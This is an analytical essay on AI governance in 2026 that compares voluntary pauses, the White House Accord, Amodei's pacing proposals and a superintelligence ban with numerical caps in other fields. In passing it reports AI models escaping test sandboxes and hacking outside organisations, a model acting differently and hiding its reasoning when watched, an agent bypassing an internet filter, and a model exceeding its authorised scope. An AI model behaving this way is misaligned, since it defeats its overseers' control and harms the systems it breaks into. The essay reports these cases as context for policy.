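The first three delays followed security incidents that became public in July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during testing and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations.

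In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the company had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and wanted to tighten its security and run more tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some other training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

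This pause is the best evidence for a written standard. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "critical" level of hacking ability, and Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to tighten its controls even if nothing had gone wrong. But the attack on Hugging Face less than a month earlier also gave it reason to make much the same changes, so an outsider can't tell whether the policy or the attack led OpenAI to stop the run. Rodriguez says AI companies almost never pause like this. Earlier models had given them less reason to pause, so the rarity of pauses before 2026 doesn't show that the policies were empty.

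OpenAI then released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, which is harder to reconcile with a strict standard. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it was told that someone was reading.

Whether this breached the policy depends on an exception. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI added a clause in 2025 that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. Anyone alleging a breach would have to show that the exception didn't apply, but most of the information about rivals' safeguards is private. If several developers adopt such a clause, one reckless release would allow all of them to lower their safeguards.

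OpenAI stopped again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got past a filter on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because that standard depended on OpenAI's own confidence, nobody else could show that the company had restarted too soon. By the end of November, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "high" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This suggests the pause didn't last long.

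OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A standard was probably the main reason for the decision, since the company set a requirement for behaviour and the model failed it. But the standard restrained the model's release rather than its training, because OpenAI had already used the compute to train the model by the time it could test it.

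Anthropic's August pause resembles OpenAI's of September. After the three break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises by trial and error. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause lasted several weeks and followed an incident, so it is weak evidence of what a standard can do alone.

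### Anthropic drops a pledge, then delays a run

Anthropic weakened its written standard that same year. In its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

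The old pledge was vague because Anthropic decided what "adequate" meant. The new one adds a second vague condition, the size of the lead, which makes a breach even harder to establish. But the old pledge's main weakness was that Anthropic could remove it without anyone else's consent. It could have removed a numerical pledge, such as a promise never to train above 10^27 FLOP, just as easily, though outsiders would have been less likely to misread the change.

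Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends commitments that companies revise often. He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases before it is ready and improves as problems appear. He concedes that they are often vague and thinly justified, and suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a fair defence of rough drafts, but it doesn't fit the February change well, because that revision replaced Anthropic's existing answer about when it would stop with a more conditional one.

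Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a large training run anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining for its next model would start in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided to require a higher level of safety for the next generation than it had at the time. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had caused the delay.

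On his account, this is the clearest case of a company applying a broad standard without being forced to. But it is weak evidence for *written* standards, because the company had already weakened its written promise to pause when it delayed the run. The willingness to hold back seems to have come from the company's leaders, who could change their minds.

Outsiders also can't easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a post on X whose writer suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the slip as restraint. Nobody had published the original start date or the conditions for starting, so outsiders can't settle this from the public record. Anthropic does report steps that a company merely running late would have had less reason to take. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security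 and related work and is moving more than 100 others, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic also listed its shares on 19 November, so investors could now bring claims over misleading statements about its plans.

The delay left much of the company's compute free for other uses. Smaller-scale research continued, and the announcement did not require any chips to stand idle. Anthropic had also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google had no reason to wait either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

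#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other measure comes closer to a rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and the other steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The number is clear, but applying it requires deciding whether the model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and whether a given job is capabilities research. Deciding whether a model advances the frontier is difficult because companies compare models on dozens of tests that rank them differently. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's proposals, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Dean and Larsen had trouble deciding what counts as capabilities research when they tried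 to cap a company's work on it.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March and on 8 March uses it to tidy up a training program's code. The work might breach the rule if it makes the next model cheaper to train, but it might not if Anthropic calls it a security fix. An employee or an evaluator inside the company could ask whether the rule allowed the work, but a member of the public wouldn't know there was anything to ask about.

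### How much time did the delays gain?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's model of AI progress to estimate what such measures achieve. The first three estimates below come from his *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Dean and Larsen.

| Measure | Milestone it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
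| A 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

All of these estimates are rough. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The group also favours compute caps, so its model isn't neutral evidence. But the order of the first two estimates makes sense. A company that postpones one run can keep experimenting meanwhile and may start the run with better methods, whereas a waiting period slows the research itself with each new AI model.

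Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days. If its researchers must wait 14 days to use each new model, they are left with the older one nearly a quarter of the time. If they must wait 60 days, they are always one model behind. So the faster a company improves its models, the more the wait restrains it, whereas a single six-week delay matters less and less.

Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company delayed by six weeks may lose customers and fall behind competitors even if the delay barely affects when anyone builds a dangerous system.

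Progress at Anthropic has also sped up. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the company's capabilities had advanced almost twice as fast over the past year, mostly because it was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If the finding is right, none of the voluntary measures comes close to offsetting the speedup. Even with a complete stop of six weeks, the company would still make about as much progress in a year as it used to make in 20 months.

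### The White House Accord

A company can easily change standards it wrote alone, so a joint standard might restrain developers better. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

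The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

- keep "robust internal controls" over its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, so that, among other things, they don't hack systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well
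- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four duties mentions compute or contains a number. An outsider could partly check two of them by seeing whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee. But a company could fully meet both and still have poor controls. There is no test for "robust", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method.

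Suppose an auditor finds that a company's controls wouldn't stop its next model from breaking out of a test. The company has promised to fix the problem, but it hasn't set a deadline or promised to stop training in the meantime. It could double the size of the training run while working on the fix and still say it was keeping its word. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Zachary Basu of Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

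The accord can't have caused the pauses of August and September, which came before it. It may matter more later, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and left open turning them into law. They could then come to agree on what words like "robust" mean, much as brokers on London's AIM market knew the unwritten 10 per cent minimum. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but didn't sign, so two of the world's largest owners of AI compute have made no such promise.

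### Amodei's five principles

In September, before the accord, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on the industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that companies should stop training.

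The essay of 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into an outline for legislation. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His outline has five principles:

1. Frontier companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
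2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.
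5. An agency would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The second principle depends on the word "unacceptable", so it is the closest thing in the current debate to a general standard of acceptable use backed by an official. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would rather have a government make them than a company that profits from the answer. This is an important difference from the pauses described above, because a government that can say no changes a developer's incentives even when its standard is vague.

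#### A number inside the principles

The 90-day waiting period is the only number in the outline. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The period is easy to calculate. A company that finishes a model on 1 March can use it for capabilities work from 30 May. But the wait applies only if the model has "significantly greater capabilities", and safety work is likely to be exempt.

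A company could take advantage of the first condition by improving its models in small steps. Suppose an agency treats a 15 per cent gain on some test as significant, and a company trains three models in a row that each gain 5 per cent. None of them triggers the wait, but the third is about 16 per cent better than the model the company began with. The agency could prevent this by measuring gains from a fixed starting point, but legislators or officials would have to write that into the rule. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement, so a version with a loose trigger would produce a shorter delay.

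#### Capability levels or compute?

UA.News reports that under the fifth principle, a law could either limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable or block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second. Diario TI adds that he proposes no specific levels and would leave them to a qualified agency, such as CAISSI, a federal AI safety body. These capability thresholds would work as conditional caps, because a developer above them would have to stop until it has matching safeguards.

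There is a good case for his choice. It would restrict a small model with dangerous skills and allow a large harmless one, which a compute cap can't do. It would also give companies a reason to invest in safety, since better safeguards would let them go further, whereas a compute cap gives careful and careless companies the same allowance.

A developer learns what a model can do only after training it. An agency could therefore apply a capability level to a release fairly directly, but to block *training* it would have to predict the result. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, go further. They argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. They fear "safety-washing", in which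 companies carry on as before with official approval.

Astra's release shows that the worry is reasonable, since the testers couldn't say whether the model was safe. A strict agency would refuse any model with such uncertainty, so almost every powerful model would fail and the scheme would amount to a pause. If the agency let doubtful models through, Westover and Sheffield would be right. Amodei's principle therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, and his preference for capability levels over compute doesn't settle that. A government could also combine capability standards with a cap on research compute, which would give evaluators time to learn to do their job.

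### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the proposal would do too much or benefit the wrong people. Hot Air calls it a fence around a few rich companies. In its view, the people qualified to inspect AI companies mostly come from the same movement as Anthropic, so their independence is a legal formality. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, said Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam added that letting the largest companies write the rules would close the market to newcomers.

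Le Pogam has a point about the officials, since a regulator with an undefined power to refuse can be captured or timid, and the companies it oversees will have far more money and expertise. The claim that Anthropic would profit from the rules is less convincing for the waiting period, which would most hurt the company with the best model. Amodei would also allow evaluators who work directly for the government, which partly answers the complaint about the auditors. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts the charge of capture because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is happening in public.

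Hot Air's other objection is that Chinese companies wouldn't be bound. It cites a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that scored 0.6 points below Astra on one index. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If a wait of 60 to 90 days sets developers back two months, as Lifland estimates, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make pacing impossible. The objection is much stronger if the lead is as small as the index implies.

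Other critics find the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety charity, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. The blogger thezvi supports the risk assessments but expects that a company could meet the letter of the requirement without its spirit. He says Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use, and reports that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised them.

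Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but attacked Anthropic's conduct. The company had supported only one federal bill, its own October draft, which was much weaker than the essay. Bullock proposed writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Until then, the principles are a statement of what the company says it would accept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's description of a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

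### Safety cases before the next step

OpenAI responded within hours. In a statement on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. UA.News describes a tiered system in which a company must prove that it has protected itself against a tier's risks before moving up to that tier. In effect, the company would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would first have to show that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

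A safety case is a large improvement on a promise to be careful because it moves the burden of proof to the developer. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the developer has to wait. A strict version of this standard should have delayed Astra's release. Its testers concluded that nobody could tell whether it was safe, and the model behaved differently when it had information that people were reading its reasoning.

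It is unclear how strictly anyone would apply OpenAI's standard. OpenAI describes no role for government and no consequence for a company that moves up without proof. It wants the industry to agree on common standards, because a careful company would otherwise lose out to careless ones. The plan addresses the right question but lets the companies decide the answer. OpenAI also suggested a numerical measure of a model's intelligence, but its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently.

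### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the harshest standard. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled in September, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

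The published definitions of superintelligence differ slightly, and none contains a compute number. The definition in the sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or has the power to destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's broader definition, taken from a summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that someone could easily modify to do so.

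The difference between the two definitions could decide whether existing models are legal. A model might write software, prove theorems and draft contracts as well as a skilled professional, but be unable to run a business for a month. The first definition probably wouldn't cover it, because it doesn't exceed people in most domains. A prosecutor could argue that the second does, because the model matches people across a fairly broad range of tasks, and could cite as evidence Amodei's own essay, which describes AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

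A developer couldn't check a planned run against either definition, just as it couldn't under the invented ban on "training on a scale that endangers the public". In the earlier example of three runs, a standard that vague restrained the developer only when the penalty was large, and here it would be very large. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance of dissolution would cost its shareholders about $15 billion on average, several times what the developer in that example earned from its largest run. The threat of prison would also deter executives, because the company can't serve their sentences for them.

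If developers believed that officials would impose such penalties, this would probably be the only broad standard strong enough to make them cut their compute use sharply. They might cut it too far and abandon systems that the sponsors never meant to ban. But a company might reasonably bet that no official would take the extraordinary step of dissolving one of the country's most valuable companies over a disputed definition. A smaller penalty that officials were willing to use could deter more.

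The pause has a better chance of working as written because it wouldn't depend on a later judgment. Developers would have to wait for the new department and then get its approval to deploy an advanced system. Someone would still have to define "advanced", and a compute threshold could identify those systems before training begins.

The bill's prospects are poor. When Sanders and Casar unveiled it, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but Trump will still be president. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has also told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial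 intelligence".

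## What happened in other fields that tried both?

The Sanders and Casar bill would imprison people for breaching a definition they can't check in advance. American courts can strike down a criminal law for being that vague. In 1998, Montana's highest court struck down a speed limit that had no number, and the state had numerical limits again five months later. Internet service, nuclear fuel, river water and toxic chemicals have also had both limits by principle and limits by number, with quite different results.

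### Montana's speed limit without a number

Montana's "reasonable and prudent" rule for daytime driving dates from 1955, although it is usually described as replacing the state's daytime speed limit in 1995. The 1955 state law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", considering the traffic, the road, the view ahead and the vehicle's brakes and weight. The Seattle Times' *Montana Preparing To Reinstate Speed Limits* (1999) reports that Congress repealed the federal speed limit in December 1995. That left the old rule as the only daytime limit on Montana's highways, while fixed limits of 65 and 55 miles per hour still applied at night.

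In March 1996, Rudy Stanko passed a highway patrol officer on a rural Montana road and continued at 85 miles per hour. The officer followed him for eight miles and ticketed him. Stanko's sports car was almost new, and the road was dry and nearly empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional frost bumps. Two juries convicted him. The Montana Supreme Court overturned the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998).

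At the hearing, the judges asked what speed would have been lawful where the officer stopped Stanko, and the Attorney General replied, "I cannot give you a number". He also couldn't give one for a new car on a clear, dry interstate with light traffic. The roughly 190 officers who patrolled the roads had no guidelines on when a speed became illegal.

The majority relied on the "void for vagueness" doctrine, which comes from the constitutional right to due process. A criminal law must give fair notice, so that a person of ordinary intelligence can tell what it forbids. It must also guide police, prosecutors and juries well enough that they don't simply apply their own preferences. The US Supreme Court has called the second requirement more important. Montana's rule failed both requirements. It listed factors for drivers to consider without saying how much weight to give each, and the court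 thought that working out a safe speed from sight lines and stopping distances was a job for highway engineers.

The dissenters had reasonable arguments. The Chief Justice observed that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Another justice thought 85 mph was plainly unreasonable on that road, because Stanko couldn't have stopped for an obstacle beyond the crest of a hill. People usually can't challenge a law as vague if it clearly covers what they did, even if it might be unclear to someone else.

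A day later the same court decided a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) and upheld his convictions for reckless driving. Officers had caught him coming over hills at 117 and 121 miles per hour. This law was also vague, since it forbade driving in "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. But it required a guilty state of mind, and the officers had relied on the hills and the narrow road as well as the speed. Stanko also challenged the law only as too vague when applied to him, and his speed made that hard to argue. The court held that a law isn't void just because marginal cases are difficult. The two officers had their own informal numbers, one treating anything above 110 as reckless and the other calling speeds near 120 unreasonable.

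A vague law is also more likely to survive a court challenge if the people it governs already agree on what its words mean. *Vagueness in Colorado Driving Laws* gives the example of a federal ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy competition. The ban survived because courts had long condemned selling below cost without a business reason in antitrust cases, and because prosecutors had to prove predatory intent.

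A criminal ban on "unacceptable" compute use would have no such history behind it. Legislators could make courts less likely to strike it down as vague by punishing only people who knew that their run was dangerous. They could also write a less precise law if they avoided criminal penalties. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1982 that laws regulating business can be less precise, partly because companies can consult lawyers and ask the regulator what the law means. Requiring approval before training would reduce the vagueness problem further. But a vague standard needs heavy penalties to restrain a large user, as the example of the three training runs showed, and courts tolerate vagueness least when the penalty is prison.

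It's unclear whether the lack of a numeric daytime speed limit made Montana's roads more dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* gives 215 road deaths in 1995, 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998. King and Sunstein's *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999) gives 265 for 1997. Deaths fell in the first full year without the daytime limit and rose by about a third in the next. The totals don't separate day from night, and the highway patrol thought that tourists were changing their routes to drive fast in Montana, which would have changed the traffic as well as the speeds. Brown's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) attributes the end of the rule more to its vagueness and nuisance than to safety.

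Numerical limits returned on 28 May 1999. Heavy Duty Trucking (1999) lists them as 75 miles per hour for cars on most interstates, and 70 by day and 65 by night on two-lane roads, with lower limits for trucks. Montana also kept the principle. The later statute, Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions, MCA*, still requires a "reasonable and prudent" speed below the maximum, so a driver doing 70 on ice can break the law. Keeping the principle is useful because a number can discourage drivers from using their judgement. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who had driven more thoughtfully under the old rule and then treated 75 as a minimum in any weather. He is only one driver, but an AI developer could easily treat a compute cap the same way and assume that any run below it is safe.

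### Comcast and "excessive" use

Comcast, the second-largest internet provider in the United States in 2008, had for years held its customers to an undefined standard for internet use. Next TV's *Comcast Caps Residential Internet Use At 250GB Per Month* reports that the company told its heaviest users to cut back below a threshold or buy a commercial service, but didn't tell them what the threshold was. HotHardware's *Comcast Announces 250 GB Broadband Cap* describes long-standing complaints about this "hidden" cap, under which Comcast could close an account without giving the customer any figures. If the complaints were right, Comcast was enforcing a numerical limit, but its customers had only a vague standard to follow.

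It seems to have restrained people. CDRinfo reports that, according to Comcast, the vast majority of the customers it contacted reduced their use voluntarily. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because Comcast could see each customer's traffic and disconnect a household at almost no cost. A customer who disputed the meaning of "excessive" had very little bargaining power.

Comcast announced in August 2008 that it would publish a limit of 250 gigabytes (GB) a month from 1 October. ABC News' *Is the End of Unlimited Internet Near?* (2008) reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 1 per cent of its 14.4 million customers. Comcast put typical use at 2 to 3 GB a month, about a hundredth of the limit. Customers who exceeded the limit twice in six months could lose their service for a year, according to TV Technology's *Comcast to cap customers’ broadband usage*.

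The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may have hurried Comcast into publishing its limit, but Comcast already had the idea. Less than a month before the announcement, the FCC had ordered the company to stop interfering with file-sharing programs, according to TV Technology's *Comcast announces monthly Internet usage threshold*. InternetNews' *Comcast's Answer to Downloaders* adds that the FCC made Comcast disclose how it managed traffic, and treats the cap as a response to the FCC. But Comcast had floated the figure of 250 GB in May, and in the announcement that Gizmodo quotes, it said that customers had asked for a specific threshold.

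Comcast's published data limit removed only some of its customers' uncertainty. Slashdot's *Comcast To Cap Data Transfers At 250 GB In October* quotes Comcast as calling the policy "the same system we have in place today", except that the company would now state a limit. Comcast might contact a customer who both used more than 250 GB and was one of its top users. Customers who stayed under the limit therefore knew they were safe, but those who exceeded it still had to guess whether Comcast would contact them. The limit worked as a safe harbour, much like the guidance that Britain's financial regulator endorsed, and the old standard still applied above it.

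A number also helps only people who can measure their own use. The Laboratorium's *On October 1, Comcast Will Break the Internet* (2008) asked why Comcast didn't print each customer's monthly total on the bill. Two years later, Consumerist's *Comcast* (2010) published a complaint from a man whose sales brochure had promised "unlimited usage". When he asked for a tool to track his data, Comcast told him that it had none in his area and that he should find one online. At 6 megabits per second, a speed that Comcast used as an example, a connection running constantly would reach the limit in

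(250 × 10^9 × 8) ÷ (6 × 10^6) ≈ 333,000 seconds

or just under four days. AI developers are much better placed, since they plan the compute for large runs in advance.

By November 2016 the number had quadrupled to one terabyte, or 1,000 GB, a month. Comcast told the FCC that this was a threshold, and that customers who wanted more data could pay for it instead of facing a "hard cap". Replacing the cap with a threshold suited a business that sells data, because heavy use mainly cost Comcast money and a charge could compensate it. A charge on very large training runs would also raise revenue, but it would restrain only the developers for whom the run was barely worth doing.

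### Iran's 300 kilograms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but allows nuclear energy for "peaceful purposes". A programme's purpose is difficult to judge because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iran maintained that its programme was strictly for civilian energy (RFE/RL, 2019), and governments that disbelieved it could argue about its intentions indefinitely.

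The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers added caps. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium makes up about 67.6 per cent of the compound's mass, so the limit in uranium alone was

300 × 0.676 ≈ 202.8 kilograms

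On 1 July 2019, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had 205.0 kilograms of enriched uranium, which was 2.2 kilograms, or about 1 per cent, over the limit (IAEA, 2019). Even this number depended on some agreed interpretation. The IAEA had added uranium in oxides and other forms to the 184.1 kilograms in hexafluoride, partly because of decisions by the commission that oversaw the nuclear deal.

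The cap was far more verifiable than the treaty's standard of "peaceful purposes", which no inspector could have measured to within 1 per cent. But this breach was easy to detect. According to Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, Iran's president had said on 8 May that the country would no longer observe the limit, and Iran announced the breach before the inspectors confirmed it. The inspectors showed that they could weigh a stockpile they had access to, but finding a hidden one would have been much harder.

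Detection didn't bring Iran back into compliance. Within about a week it was also enriching uranium beyond the 3.67 per cent limit, as the IAEA reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The Institute for Science and International Security reported that by 19 August Iran held 357.4 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, 19 per cent over the stockpile limit, some of it enriched to 4.5 per cent. Russia's deputy foreign minister called the first breach regrettable but said nobody should overdramatise it.

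Iran breached the limit mostly for reasons unrelated to the number itself. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, quoted in Iran News Daily, described the breach as a planned response to that withdrawal and to Europe's failure to preserve the agreement. Iran was already facing much of the penalty for non-compliance while it was still complying, so it had little more to lose by getting caught.

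The caps also let Iran choose how far to breach them. Metzler (2019) reported in *UN Atomic Watchdog* that Iran continued to admit inspectors and kept 125.5 tonnes of heavy water, below a separate limit of 130. The Iran Primer judged the breaches so far reversible and too small to make much difference to how quickly Iran could produce material for a bomb. The numbers gave everyone a clear measure of how serious the dispute was, and the other governments had time to negotiate. But those governments also needed something to offer or threaten, which more accurate measurement couldn't provide.

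### The Colorado River Compact

In November 1922, negotiators for seven American states divided the Colorado River into an upper and a lower basin and gave each 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The lower basin could later increase its use by another million acre-feet a year. The upper states wanted a fixed share because western water law favours whoever uses the water first, and California was growing much faster.

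The negotiators thought their main division of 15 million acre-feet left about a quarter of the system's water unallocated, so they must have assumed a total of roughly 20 million. The river has averaged between 14 and 15 million over the past century, and nearer 12 million since 2000. Those averages are for the flow at Lee Ferry, where the basins meet in Arizona, as it would be if no one upstream took water out. They exclude tributaries that join further down, so the comparison isn't exact, but the negotiators were clearly far too optimistic.

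The compact's wording made the mistake worse for the upper basin. The upper states must not cause the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. Averaging over ten years allows for a few dry ones, but it doesn't help if the river shrinks permanently. If 15 million acre-feet a year reach Lee Ferry, each basin can have 7.5 million. If only 12 million do, the lower basin is still due 7.5 million and the upper basin has 4.5 million left, so a 20 per cent drop in the river cuts the upper basin's supply by 40 per cent. If the compact had divided the flow equally by percentage, each basin would have received 6 million.

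TreeFlow's *The Compact and Lees Ferry* describes how drought and rising use after 2000 reduced Lake Powell, the reservoir above Lee Ferry, to a third of its capacity. The upper states then risked having to cut their own use to supply the lower basin. How much they owe may depend on the compact's wording, which requires them not to "deplete" the river and, as TreeFlow points out, doesn't use the word "deliver". If a drier climate reduces the flow, the upper states can argue that they didn't deplete it. The compact also divides "beneficial consumptive use" without defining it. So although the compact uses a precise-looking number, two of the most consequential questions were left to later judgement.

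Correcting the number is difficult because the compact grants the shares "in perpetuity". The compact needed the agreement of the states and of Congress, and didn't come into effect until 1929. Changing the number means persuading some of the same states to give up water that they have a legal right to and that their farms and cities now use. A state that benefits from the old number can refuse. Montana could change its speed limit with an ordinary law, and in 2015 Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 375* proposed raising the 75 mph limit to 80. Comcast could change its limit without anyone's consent. How easily a number can change therefore depends on who has to agree. A compute treaty that gave each country a permanent share would be more like the compact than like a speed limit.

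California, a very large user of the river, also accepted a cap. Congress would not let the compact take effect without all seven states until California promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to take no more than 4.4 million acre-feet of the lower basin's 7.5 million, plus a share of any surplus. California agreed because the same federal law authorised the dam it wanted on the river. Governments could offer AI developers something similar in return for accepting a cap, such as power supplies or public contracts, though a developer would probably want the cap to expire.

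### A ban by purpose and a list of quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses a principle for its ban and numbers for most of its inspections. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). The lists leave out chlorine because factories and waterworks use huge amounts of it, but the ban still covers a shell filled with it.

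The convention's exceptions also depend on purpose. Its text, as reproduced by India's national authority (NACWC), permits industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful uses, as well as work on protection against chemical attack. The amount of a chemical is evidence of its purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of a nerve agent may be testing gas masks, but that work would not require ten tonnes.

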